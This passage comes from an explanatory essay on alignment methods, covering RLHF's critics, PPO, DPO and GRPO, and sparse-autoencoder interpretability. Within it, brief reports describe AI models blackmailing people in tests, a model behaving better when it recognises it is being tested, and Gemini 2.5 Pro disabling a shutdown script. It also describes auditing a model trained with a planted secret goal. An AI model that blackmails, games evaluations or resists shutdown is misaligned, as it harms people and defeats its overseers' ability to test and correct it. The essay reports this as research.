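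Christiano's argument is a stronger version of Peirce's advice to try the quicker hypothesis first. Peirce's scientist saves time if the quick test succeeds, whereas Christiano expected the quick method to make the slower ones require less work even if it eventually failed. The argument still depends on researchers moving on to the slower methods. Christiano warned against vaguely associating progress on RLHF with progress on alignment.

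The harshest version of the opposing case is the post *RLHF is the worst possible thing done when facing the alignment problem*. It argues that RLHF makes AI more useful, which puts companies that adopt it ahead and speeds up development. It also argues that well-behaved chatbots lead people to conclude that alignment is going well, while the training hides faults that researchers would otherwise study. Much of the post depends on a further prediction that AI systems will eventually fight each other without restraint and too fast for people to give useful feedback. A commenter objected that this made the dispute more about AI risk in general than about RLHF, whose developers probably never meant it to give machines the right values.

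Christiano answered the charge that RLHF hides problems by arguing that researchers can still train models without it, or with deliberately weak raters, and study what goes wrong. He expected RLHF to make realistic failures easier to produce, because researchers could watch a model learn to fool the people who rate it. He also doubted that developers without RLHF would have looked for deeper solutions, and thought they would have found some cruder way to stop a chatbot from embarrassing them.

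Later experience partly supports him. Anthropic had trained its earlier models to behave well, and researchers still caught them blackmailing people in tests. But this is weak evidence about faults that raters and researchers both miss, which the critics worry about most.

### Would others have built it anyway?

Christiano responded to the charge that RLHF sped up AI by arguing that the technique mattered little to companies' profits at the time. He said that training on good examples worked nearly as well, and that others would have developed RLHF once it became commercially important. Critics found this hard to believe just after ChatGPT's success. One pointed out that ChatGPT came well over a year after GPT-3, and that the only other laboratory to set up RLHF in that time was Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees.

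The evidence on how much RLHF improved the product is mixed. In the InstructGPT experiments, raters preferred the RLHF model to one trained only on examples about 73 percent of the time. That is a substantial difference, but the RLHF model had also received a large amount of extra human feedback. Christiano thought comparisons between two later OpenAI models, one trained with reinforcement learning and one without, showed real but modest gains. He attributed ChatGPT's success more to its free and convenient chat window, and to the fact that the public didn't know how good language models had already become.

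The critic replied that RLHF might matter less for the average answer than for avoiding terrible ones. His example was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became notorious for hostile replies in February 2023. The comparison would be a good one if Microsoft had trained the chatbot without RLHF, but that was an outsider's guess, and others thought poor training data could explain the behaviour.

The two sides were closer on the size of the effect than their tone suggested. Christiano guessed that releasing ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks, and the critic guessed eight to sixteen. Neither could measure it reliably. Even *RLHF is the worst possible thing done when facing the alignment problem* concedes that somebody else would probably have invented the method.

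If so, this weakens the case for RLHF as much as the case against it, because its developers deserve credit or blame only for the effects of making it available somewhat earlier. Christiano accepted that timing was what mattered, and thought an early start was valuable because it let people begin on the next problem sooner.

### The next steps

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues wanted to extend human feedback to tasks whose results people cannot easily evaluate, perhaps by training AI systems to help with the evaluation. OpenAI took a step in this direction the following year by training models to summarise whole books. The models summarised short passages, then combined the summaries, so a person could judge each stage without reading the entire book.

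Progress after that was slower than the developers had hoped. Christiano had planned to have a prototype of iterated amplification around the end of 2018. In this method, people use AI helpers to judge harder work. He later admitted that he had expected such methods to start working on models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need.

By 2023 OpenAI's alignment leaders were openly treating RLHF as insufficient. Jan Leike told 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, that "we fundamentally don't think that RLHF will scale". OpenAI had just promised 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team that aimed to solve, within four years, the problem of aligning far more capable systems. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after both of the team's leaders left.

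The number of people working on the next steps was also small. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* counted about seven researchers on OpenAI's scalable alignment team, in a company of about 400. It attributed this more to a shortage of suitable researchers than to reluctance to hire them. The count leaves out some people who did relevant work, but it suggests that RLHF's success had not yet drawn many people to the problems it was supposed to open up.

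Some of the intended work did happen. Researchers now routinely use AI systems to evaluate other AI systems, as in Constitutional AI, though often on questions that people could judge for themselves. They also build model organisms with deliberate flaws, much as Christiano had hoped. Debate remains mostly a research topic.

So developers were much quicker to adopt extensions that fitted the existing pipeline and improved the next product than extensions meant for tasks beyond human judgement. This is fairly weak evidence that RLHF held back something better, even though it looks like lock-in. If Christiano is right that the harder methods needed much larger models, researchers who had never built RLHF would also have had to wait for those models.

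## PPO, DPO and GRPO: the choice of training algorithm and the software behind it

Developers mostly chose extensions of RLHF that worked with the software they already had. Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that this is common in computing, where a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than its rivals.

### The hardware lottery

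Hooker's main example is the neural network. Most of the algorithms for deep networks existed by the end of the 1980s, but most researchers did not accept the approach as promising until decades later. Neural networks need huge numbers of simple multiplications that can run in parallel, but the ordinary processors of the 1980s carried out instructions largely one after another. Graphics chips (GPUs), developed for video games and animation, turned out to be good at this parallel work. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

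Software mattered too. Until the mid-1990s, most AI researchers programmed in LISP or Prolog, which suited the rival approach of writing down knowledge as logical rules but were awkward for neural networks. Hooker thinks this helped keep that approach popular, though she acknowledges that it is hard to know how an idea would have fared on different hardware. Much larger datasets also became available around the same time as the GPUs, so the chips were probably not the whole explanation.

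Mince, Dinh and colleagues (2023) measured part of the problem in *The Grand Illusion* by running just over 60 functions from each of three popular machine-learning libraries on a GPU and on a TPU, Google's own chip for neural networks. Of the PyTorch functions, 8 percent failed at least partly on the GPU and 44 percent on the TPU, and 81.4 percent ran more than ten times slower on the TPU. JAX, a library Google designed with the TPU in mind, had almost no trouble on either chip. The most widely used functions were about as likely to fail as obscure ones.

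These tests used small functions that finish quickly, and Mince and colleagues note that long training runs may behave differently, so the slowdowns are a poor guide to how much a whole project would slow down. But a researcher whose idea depends on one of the failing functions has to write a replacement before she can test the idea.

Two Google DeepMind researchers describe a case of increasing returns in a post on the blog Computer Architecture Today. Nobody uses an unusual type of chip because the software does not support it, and nobody writes the software because nobody uses the chip. They also give the opposite view, that when everybody uses the same machines, ideas compete on more equal terms and any improvement to the machines helps everyone.

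PPO, DPO and GRPO, three algorithms for post-training, compete on fairly equal terms. They run on the same chips and start from the same kind of pretrained model, and they differ mainly in how much memory, software and tuning they need. Researchers have also compared two of them directly on the same data, whereas nobody managed to compare nuclear reactors so directly.

### Why PPO is awkward

To balance the reward model's scores against the penalty for moving away from the starting model, proximal policy optimization (PPO) keeps four networks available at once:

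- the language model in training;
- a frozen copy of it from before this stage, for calculating the penalty;
- the reward model;
- the value model, which predicts from a half-written answer what the final score will be.

*RPEG* (2026), a paper on training software, breaks a round of PPO into six operations. The language model writes answers to a batch of prompts, the other three networks process those answers, and the algorithm then updates the language model and the value model.

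PPO compares an answer's score with the score the value model predicted, and the difference is called the advantage. If the value model predicted 3 and the answer scores 5, the advantage is +2 and PPO makes the words in that answer more likely. If the value model had predicted 6, the advantage would be −1 and PPO would make the same words less likely. In practice, PPO calculates an advantage for each token, which may be only part of a word.

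PPO also limits how far the model can move in one update. For each word, it maximises

min(ρ*A*, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × *A*),

where *A* is the advantage and ρ is the word's new probability divided by its old one. "Clip" means that values of ρ outside the range count as the nearest end of it. With ε = 0.2 and a positive advantage, there is nothing to gain from making a word more than 1.2 times as likely.

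PPO takes a lot of memory. According to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), each weight takes 18 bytes in a network being trained and 2 bytes in a frozen one. With networks of 7 billion weights, supervised fine-tuning therefore needs 126 gigabytes. PPO trains two networks and keeps two frozen, so it needs (18 + 18 + 2 + 2) × 7 = 280 gigabytes, compared with the 80 gigabytes on a high-end GPU in 2023.

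Engineers soon found ways to use less memory. *Efficient RLHF* (Santacroce, Lu and colleagues, 2023) trained only small sets of add-on weights, which reduced the estimated memory for a 7-billion-weight model from about 220 gigabytes to 68, enough to fit on one such GPU. So memory was a serious nuisance for small teams, but it did not rule PPO out.

Tuning was harder to avoid. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists 21 settings for its own version of PPO. It also compares that version with four other open versions on eight implementation details, such as whether to rescale the scores, and no two of the five match on all eight. Some choices mattered a lot. For instance, training sometimes collapsed when the researchers went through the prompts more than once.

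Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, show how a first attempt at PPO could mislead a team into concluding that it makes models worse. They started with a model that solved 38.6 percent of a set of introductory programming problems. After training with a basic version of PPO, it solved 18.0 percent. They then rescaled the advantages, used larger batches, and slowly updated the normally frozen copy of the model to follow the one being trained. With all three changes, the PPO-trained model solved 44.4 percent.

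### How DPO works

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which optimizes the same objective with a single loss, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

The derivation begins with the ideal result of RLHF, in which training has multiplied each answer's original probability by an amount proportional to e^(*r*/β):

π\*(*y*|*x*) = π₀(*y*|*x*) × e^(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β) / *Z*(*x*).

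Here π\* is the ideal model, and *Z*(*x*) is the number that makes the probabilities of all the answers to a prompt add up to 1. The other symbols mean the same as in the RLHF objective. The formula is hard to use directly, because finding *Z*(*x*) means adding up a term for every possible answer.

But one can rearrange it to give the score:

*r*(*x*, *y*) = β log(π\*(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*)) + β log *Z*(*x*).

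This means that a model trained to the ideal point implies a score for every answer. Apart from the *Z* term, the score depends only on how much more likely the answer has become. The reward model's loss uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. *Z*(*x*) is the same for both answers, so it cancels out. Substituting the rest into that loss gives the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ(β log(π(*y*_w|*x*) / π₀(*y*_w|*x*)) − β log(π(*y*_l|*x*) / π₀(*y*_l|*x*))).

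Again, *y*_w is the preferred answer and *y*_l the rejected one. The only networks left are the language model and its frozen copy. Developers can minimise the loss on a fixed set of comparisons, much as in supervised fine-tuning, and the model does not have to generate any answers during training.

Suppose β = 0.1 and the two logarithms are +2 and −1. The preferred answer is now about 7.4 times as likely as before training, and the rejected one about 0.37 times as likely. The difference between the logarithms is 3, and multiplying it by β gives 0.3. Since σ(0.3) = 0.574, the loss is −log 0.574, or about 0.55. Before training, both logarithms are 0 and the loss is 0.69. If the model had moved the wrong way, with −1 for the preferred answer and +2 for the rejected one, the loss would be 0.85.

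A weakness of this formula is that the loss depends only on the gap between the two logarithms, so −1 and −4 also give 0.55, even though the preferred answer has become less likely. The probability taken from these two answers must go to other answers, which the raters may never have seen.

Xu and colleagues give an extreme example in which a model has three possible answers. It starts by giving each of the first two half the time and never gives the third. The data contains only one comparison, which ranks the first answer above the second. The DPO loss is at its minimum whenever the second answer has a probability of zero, even if the model now gives the third answer 90 percent of the time. The penalty in PPO's objective would keep the third answer's probability at zero. Real models do not start from exact zeros, but Xu and colleagues found a milder form of the problem in a small simulation,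 where DPO raised the probability of an answer outside the comparisons from 0.11 to 0.23.

### How DPO spread

According to the survey, DPO needs 140 gigabytes of memory to train a 7-billion-weight model, half as much as PPO. Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare each model's summaries with human-written ones. The DPO model's summaries won about 61 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for PPO at its best setting, even though the researchers had done almost no tuning of DPO. When people compared the two models' summaries directly, they preferred DPO's 58 percent of the time.

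Open libraries made DPO available quickly. Hugging Face's post-training library, TRL, included it by August 2023, about three months after the DPO paper appeared. In October, a Hugging Face team published Zephyr, a chat model trained with DPO. The Allen Institute for AI also used DPO to train TÜLU 2, as did the French company Mistral for Mixtral-Instruct. Ivison and colleagues describe all three models as high-performing and attribute DPO's popularity among open-source developers to its ease of use.

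Libraries had also influenced the evidence for DPO. For one experiment, Rafailov and colleagues used PPO as it came in the open library TRLX, as well as a version they had tuned themselves. For another, they took a ready-made PPO model from the same source and could not get it to do better than the untrained model it was based on. These choices were reasonable because they compare DPO with the PPO a typical researcher could easily use at the time, but PPO at its best may be much better.

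Libraries can also help with PPO, the harder method. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) reports that PPO training was unstable until the team rescaled the advantages. TRL and TRLX rescale them in roughly the same way, so their users didn't have to discover the trick themselves.

The difficulty of using PPO affected big companies less. Xu and colleagues observed in 2024 that the best-known products, ChatGPT and Claude, were trained with PPO, while DPO often did best on academic tests. A company with a large engineering team can spend months getting PPO to work, but a university group usually can't, so tractability probably had more influence on what academics used.

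### Which algorithm gives better models?

The two large comparisons from 2024 both favoured PPO, but by very different amounts.

| Comparison | Measure | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues | Summaries that beat human-written ones | 61% | 57% |
| Xu and colleagues | Wins in head-to-head dialogue (28% were ties) | 30% | 42% |
| Xu and colleagues | Competition programming problems solved | 0% | 22.4% |
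| Ivison and colleagues | Average score over six kinds of test | 57.7 | 58.4 |

DPO's score of zero is the most dramatic result but one of the least informative, because it seems to reflect a failed training run more than the method itself. The model had solved 15.2 percent of the problems before DPO and produced meaningless scraps of code afterwards. DPO did somewhat better when the researchers repeatedly generated new answers, labelled them and trained again, but the model still solved only 3.2 percent, far fewer than before training. Programming tasks also give PPO an advantage, because software can test each answer the model writes.

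Mismatched data explains some of DPO's failures. In a safety experiment, Xu and colleagues applied DPO to a model that had not been fine-tuned on similar data, and only 55.4 percent of its answers were safe, compared with 99.5 percent for PPO. Fine-tuning the model on safe answers first raised DPO's figure to 71.8 percent. Repeated rounds of DPO on fresh answers raised it to 99.9 percent, but the answers were much less helpful than PPO's. The repeated rounds also required a reward model, which removed much of DPO's simplicity.

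The comparison by Ivison and colleagues is a better guide to ordinary use. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model with PPO and with DPO on the same five preference datasets. PPO scored higher overall on every dataset, by an average of 0.7 points. It scored 2.9 points higher on coding and 2.3 points higher on safety, but 2.5 points lower on truthfulness.

PPO's safety advantage comes almost entirely from one dataset, where it was 12.1 points safer. That dataset came from a website where volunteers often preferred toxic answers. On the other four, the difference was never more than 0.7 points, and it slightly favoured DPO on three. PPO's deficit in truthfulness also varied by dataset. PPO was 2.2 points more truthful on the best dataset but 8 points less truthful on another. These results therefore don't show that either algorithm is generally safer or more truthful.

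The choice of data mattered more than the choice of algorithm. DPO models trained on the best and worst of the five datasets differed by 6.3 points. PPO took three days on a large cluster of TPUs, plus about ten hours to train the reward model, while DPO took nine hours. A team with a fixed budget could therefore try perhaps eight or nine datasets with DPO in the time one PPO run takes, and might gain more from better data than from PPO.

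A team that starts with DPO can still move on to PPO. Ivison and colleagues used DPO to compare 14 preference datasets, and ran PPO only on a selection of them. On the best dataset, PPO raised the average score from 61.0 to 62.2, and a larger reward model raised it to 62.8. Peirce's advice worked as intended here, because starting with the easier method reduced the number of PPO runs needed, and the researchers still went on to the harder one.

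### GRPO and the return of reinforcement learning

In February 2024, DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a different simplification that keeps most of PPO but removes the value model.

The value model is usually about as large as the language model, and it has a difficult job. The reward model scores only the finished answer, but the value model has to predict that score after every word. GRPO instead has the language model write a group of answers to the same question and compares each answer with the group's average. The advantage of answer *i* is

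*A*_i = (*r*_i − mean of the group's scores) / standard deviation of the group's scores.

Every word in an answer gets the same advantage. Suppose the model writes four answers to a mathematics problem, and correct answers score 1 and wrong ones 0. If one answer is correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If three are correct, each has an advantage of 0.58 and the wrong one has −1.73. The model therefore learns most from rare successes on hard problems and rare failures on easy ones. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

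DeepSeek used GRPO with 64 answers per question to train a 7-billion-weight model, raising its accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8 to 51.7 percent. Because this compares the trained model with the starting model, it shows that GRPO worked but not that it was better than PPO.

GRPO is simpler still when a program can check the answers, because developers no longer need a reward model. If they also drop the penalty for moving away from the starting point, they don't need the frozen copy either, and only one of PPO's four networks remains. This saves memory, but the model must write many answers to every question, and Ivison and colleagues found that writing answers already took more than 95 percent of PPO's training time.

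GRPO was published in February 2024 but became widely used only after DeepSeek released R1, a model that was very good at reasoning, in January 2025. The method was equally simple throughout, so ease alone does not explain when it became popular. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) attributes its popularity to both its efficiency and R1's success. TRL added GRPO in the same month as R1's release, whereas library support for DPO had come before the best-known models that used it. Good software can help a method spread, but sometimes it takes a conspicuous success to give people a reason to write that software.

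After that, GRPO spread quickly to other tasks. *Reasoning Beyond Limits*, a survey from March 2025, describes its use in SWE-RL, which trained a model to repair software by comparing its repairs with those programmers had made. The model solved 41.0 percent of the problems in a standard test, among the best results for a medium-sized model at the time.

Researchers began to change GRPO almost at once. One popular variant, DAPO, skips questions when the group's answers are all right or all wrong, and allows unlikely words to gain probability faster. *AgentMath* (2025) combines GRPO with some of DAPO's changes and drops the penalty, as does *Reasoning Curriculum*. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (May 2026) also used GRPO without the penalty and had a program check the answers. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) treats the three methods as different uses of the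 standard deviation of a group's scores.

GRPO was still the usual baseline in October 2026. *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a variant that scored 6.0 points higher than plain GRPO on five mathematics tests, though the uncertainty is large (95 percent interval 1.6 to 10.6 points). The variant took almost no extra time to run, and the researchers could test it in a training run of about 11 hours.

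These papers show what researchers use for mathematics and similar tasks, but little about how companies train their products. Neither PPO nor DPO has disappeared. *RPEG* still covered PPO in November 2026, and for Olmo 3, in late 2025, Ettinger and colleagues used DPO and then a modified form of GRPO. Developers who want a model to be both pleasant and good at mathematics have reason to use more than one algorithm.

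### The algorithm changes, but the pipeline stays

Open-source developers adopted DPO within months of its publication, and many added or switched to GRPO less than two years later. This is strong evidence that no single algorithm is locked in.

Switching algorithms is easy partly because very little depends on the choice once training is over. A chatbot's users don't need to know whether its developers used PPO or DPO, and the finished model runs on the same software either way. Developers can also reuse most of their data and software. DPO learns from the same comparisons as a reward model, and GRPO can use much of the software that PPO uses to write and score answers. Libraries such as TRL offer several algorithms, so trying another one may take a day's work.

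Careful tests in 2024 found PPO slightly better than DPO on average, but the difference was small enough that DPO, the easier method, could well have been the right choice for a team with little computing power. The field later returned to reinforcement learning with GRPO, which is closer to PPO than to DPO because the model again writes its own answers and learns from their scores. People returned largely because of one impressive model and because GRPO was a simpler form of reinforcement learning, so tractability, which had encouraged the choice of DPO, also helped to reverse it.

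The pipeline around the algorithms has changed much less. PPO, DPO and GRPO all start with a pretrained model, usually after some supervised fine-tuning, and need a person, a network or a program to judge finished answers, so developers can swap one for another. A technique that changes the pretraining text, or that has two models argue before a judge, does not fit into this pipeline as easily. Each better algorithm also makes the existing pipeline more useful, which gives developers another reason to keep it. The pipeline can therefore stay locked in while the algorithms change rapidly, and those changes might even contribute to the lock-in.

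It is unclear whether this lock-in would be harmful. PPO and DPO could be compared because it was practical for one team to try both on the same data. Nobody has put nearly as much effort into developing a different pipeline, so there is no similar comparison to show whether a better one exists. The current pipeline may have lasted simply because it works well.

The choice of algorithm probably matters less for the safety of much more capable systems than the amount of research on it might suggest. PPO and DPO learn from the same human judgements, so both pass on the raters' mistakes. GRPO avoids this problem when a program checks the answers, but nobody has a program that can check whether a model is being honest about its plans.

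Some of GRPO's conveniences may also be less suitable outside mathematics. Dropping the penalty does little harm if the score reliably shows whether an answer is right, but a learned reward model makes mistakes that the penalty guards against. A developer who copies a popular recipe for mathematics to train a model on human preferences could save some memory but lose that protection.

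## Sparse autoencoders: a popular interpretability tool meets practical tests

No program can check a model's honesty from its answers, so interpretability researchers hope to check it from the numbers the model computes as it processes and generates text. From late 2023, many of them worked on the same tool, the sparse autoencoder. It was easy to improve and produced striking examples, but in 2025 several teams compared it with much simpler methods, which usually performed better.

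### Separating mixed concepts

A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for each word it reads. Each position in a list is a neuron, and a single neuron usually helps represent many concepts, which makes it harder to interpret. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (Naseem, 2026) describes the usual explanation, superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping patterns, each spread across several neurons.

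Suppose a model uses two neurons to represent three concepts. Baseball has the pattern (1, 0), France has (0, 1), and grammar mistakes have (1, 1), so each neuron responds to two concepts. If both neurons have the value 1, the text may contain a grammar mistake, or it may be about baseball in France. When all three concepts are rare, a grammar mistake is more likely, because the other explanation requires two rare concepts at once.

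A sparse autoencoder applies this reasoning to thousands of neurons. It is a small network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, few of them active at once. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, write it as

*z* = σ(*xW*_enc + *b*_enc) and *x̂* = *zW*_dec + *b*_dec.

The first equation turns the activations *x* into a list *z* of feature strengths, where σ sets weak features to zero. The second uses the features to rebuild the activations as *x̂*. Each row of *W*_dec is one feature's pattern. Training adjusts the *W*s and *b*s to minimise

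loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₀.

The first term is the reconstruction error, and ‖*z*‖₀ is the number of active features, so each active feature adds λ to the loss. Suppose the two neurons above have activations of 1 and 0.9. The baseball feature at strength 1 and the France feature at 0.9 reproduce these exactly, for a loss of 2λ. The grammar mistakes feature alone, at strength 0.95, gives an error of 0.05 on each neuron, for a loss of λ + 0.005. Using the single feature therefore gives a lower loss if λ is above 0.005. A higher λ gives simpler but less accurate explanations.

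Real sparse autoencoders are much larger. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models, includes some with a million features. In some of them about ten features are active at a time, and in others more than a hundred.

Researchers don't specify in advance what the network's features should mean. Usually a language model reads the passages in which a feature is most active and writes a label for it. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes features for mentions of living rooms, references to women, and ungrammatical text. The labels can be wrong. One feature was excellent at detecting text about Italy, but its label was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

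### Why the method spread

*Towards Monosemanticity*, which Anthropic published in October 2023, did most to popularise sparse autoencoders. Researchers can also use the method to change what a model does, by setting a feature to a high value and passing the altered activations to the rest of the model. This is called steering. In a memorable demonstration in 2024, Anthropic turned up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and its model brought the bridge into its answers.

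Researchers also had a score to improve, which was how accurately a sparse autoencoder reconstructed the activations with a given number of active features. Kantamneni and colleagues list eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. They note that such scores are tractable to optimise but do not necessarily reflect how well anyone understands the model.

Training a full set of sparse autoencoders takes a lot of computing power, but researchers can use ones that others have already trained. Gemma Scope and a similar collection for Meta's Llama models are free to download, and the website Neuronpedia lets people look up features and their labels. Jørgensen and Hansen ran most of their experiments within 24 hours on one machine, and some could run on a gaming graphics card, so a student could start within days. Researchers even preferred to test the method on models that already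 had sparse autoencoders.

Large laboratories were equally keen. In an early progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to do more basic science on sparse autoencoders and to scale them to larger models.

### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from that team reported a test on a practical task. They reasoned that if sparse autoencoders were going to help with something as hard as catching a deceptive model, they should already make something new possible.

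The task was to detect whether a user wanted to do harm, even if the prompt included a jailbreak (text meant to bypass a model's safety training). The team trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from different datasets, with different jailbreaks. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as one asking for synonyms of the key words in a dangerous question.

The rival method was a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. It learns the weights from labelled examples and needs very little compute. The team expected the probe to do well on familiar kinds of prompt but to pick up accidental patterns that would mislead it on new ones. A classifier built from a few meaningful features seemed less likely to pick up such patterns.

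Instead, the linear probe did better than the sparse autoencoder features. The team measured the chance that a classifier scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on new ones. No single feature could fit even the training data. About 20 features together could, but they did clearly worse than the probe on the new prompts. Training the sparse autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

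It is hard to tell from this how promising the method is. Harmful intent may be a vague mixture of concepts that even a perfect sparse autoencoder would not isolate. Or the model may represent it as a clear concept that these autoencoders failed to learn, in which case better ones might succeed. There is some evidence that the autoencoders lose information. Probes trained on the reconstructed activations scored 0.048 lower on the new prompts than probes trained on the original activations. Smith and colleagues guessed that several of these problems were present at once.

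Kantamneni and colleagues ran a much broader test, with 113 datasets on subjects from grammar to basketball players. For each dataset, they used one set of examples to pick the best of several ordinary classifiers and another to measure its accuracy. They then repeated this with sparse autoencoders among the options. Sparse autoencoders were picked for 14 datasets, but including them slightly lowered the average accuracy. Sparse autoencoders also gave no overall advantage when there were very few training examples, one answer was much rarer than the other, or many labels were wrong.

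One reason is that a feature can learn an English phrase rather than the idea behind it. The feature for living rooms detected the phrase almost perfectly in English, with a score of 0.99, but the score fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the prompts into French.

This study also shows how a weak comparison can make a method look better than it is. Probes that used sparse autoencoder features from only the last word of a prompt beat ordinary probes 2.2 percent of the time. With features from every word, they won 19.6 percent of the time, which looked like progress. The researchers then let the ordinary probes use every word too, and the figure fell to 8.7 percent. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the study, they wrote that this pattern kept recurring and that they had really wanted sparse autoencoders to win.

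The two studies are not fully independent, since Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both. But both had also helped build Gemma Scope, so they had reason to hope that sparse autoencoders would do well.

### Steering

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested how well different methods detect concepts and steer a model towards them. They used two Gemma models and samples of 500 concepts, which they took from Gemma Scope's own feature labels. For steering, a language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the user's instruction, and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

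3 / (1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c*).

An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5 overall. A zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero, so a fluent, helpful answer that never mentions the concept gets a zero.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0.5 is guessing) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model in the prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | not tested |
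| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Counting words | not applicable | 0.914 |

Difference in means is a very simple method. Researchers average the activations for text that contains a concept, average them for text that does not, and subtract the second average from the first. This method had the best detection score in the study. Sparse autoencoders detected concepts much better when the researchers used labelled examples to find the right feature, but even then they did only about as well as a method that counts words.

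The steering results are weaker evidence against sparse autoencoders than they appear. Difference in means also did badly, so much of the gap between sparse autoencoders and prompting reflects the general difficulty of steering through activations. Prompting also benefits from developers training these models to follow instructions. Wu and colleagues also blamed the automatic labels, which often described individual words rather than broader ideas.

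Later work supports that explanation. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, closed most of the gap by choosing features for their effect on the model's output. The text that activates a feature turned out to be a poor guide to what amplifying the feature does. Jørgensen and Hansen labelled features by matching them to tags on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". Their features steered about as well as LoRA had in the 2025 study, but still less well overall than prompting.

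This is an improvement, but the comparison favors sparse autoencoders. Jørgensen and Hansen kept the 50 best matches between features and tags in each run, whereas Wu and colleagues sampled their concepts at random. A developer who wants to steer towards a particular concept may find that no feature fits it well. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as controlled damage to the model and think it is more useful in research than in products.

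### Finding things nobody was looking for

Unlike linear probes, sparse autoencoders don't need labelled examples, so they can be used when nobody knows in advance what to look for. They have done best in those cases.

Smith and colleagues found a use of this kind during their negative study. One of the best features for separating harmful prompts from harmless ones seemed to respond to question marks, and when they checked the data, they found that only the harmless set contained questions. They fixed this before comparing the methods, which probably helped the linear probe as well. Kantamneni and colleagues also used features to find faults in datasets, but then showed that ordinary classifiers could find the same faults.

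The successes most relevant to safety are in auditing, where researchers examine a model for hidden problems. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* discusses an experiment in which Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a secret goal and asked other researchers to find it. Sparse autoencoders helped them find it. But the investigators also had a dataset that contained some of the suspicious training documents, so some of their solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search. It is unclear whether the same approach would find a goal that nobody had planted.

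In another project, researchers studying why models make things up came across features that were active only for people and places the model knew about. Turning these features up or down could make a model invent an answer instead of admitting ignorance, or refuse to answer a simple question. To find these features with a probe, a researcher would have had to think of looking for them first.

Research on sparse autoencoders remained active in late 2026, mostly on which features to use. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the features with the highest statistical scores are often not the best ones for steering. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) could partly predict from an autoencoder's weights how far they would have to turn a feature up. In one of their models, though, they could predict only whether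 a feature could steer at all. These refinements are useful but much more modest than the early hope that sparse autoencoders would make models easy to understand.

### The turn to proxy tasks

Smith and colleagues suspected that the field had put too much effort into sparse autoencoders, though they did not call them useless, and their team made the work a lower priority. Later in 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* drew a wider conclusion about how to judge progress. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and had judged progress by reconstruction and sparsity. It now thought that relying on these measures had been a mistake, because nobody knew how much a somewhat lower reconstruction error mattered, and it had learned far more from tests on practical tasks.

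The team now advises researchers to choose a "North Star", a goal that would help advanced AI go well, and a proxy task that they can measure on today's models. If the goal is to find hidden aims in future systems, the proxy task might be to find one that a colleague has planted in a current model. The team also recommends trying the simplest methods first. It advises researchers who are exploring without a proxy task to stop after a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and look for one.

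The team's main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model misbehaved in 0 percent of them, but it had also become good at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a pattern of activity associated with being tested, the rate rose to roughly 8 percent. They had found the best pattern by comparing a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The pattern might itself have contained something related to misbehaviour, but the team doubts that this explains the result.

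Sometimes researchers don't need to look inside the model. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that was about to shut it down, researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about whether to finish its task first. They told the model in the prompt that shutdown took priority, and it then always complied.

Such cases are a good reason to try simple methods first, as Peirce would have advised. The argument for giving up on full understanding is weaker, because it depends partly on a judgement about time. The team wants its work to be useful within about ten years and gives particular weight to the possibility that very advanced AI arrives within two to five years. It accepts that curiosity-driven research may produce more of the biggest breakthroughs and wants some of it to continue, but argues that too many interpretability researchers already prefer it.

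### The case for full understanding

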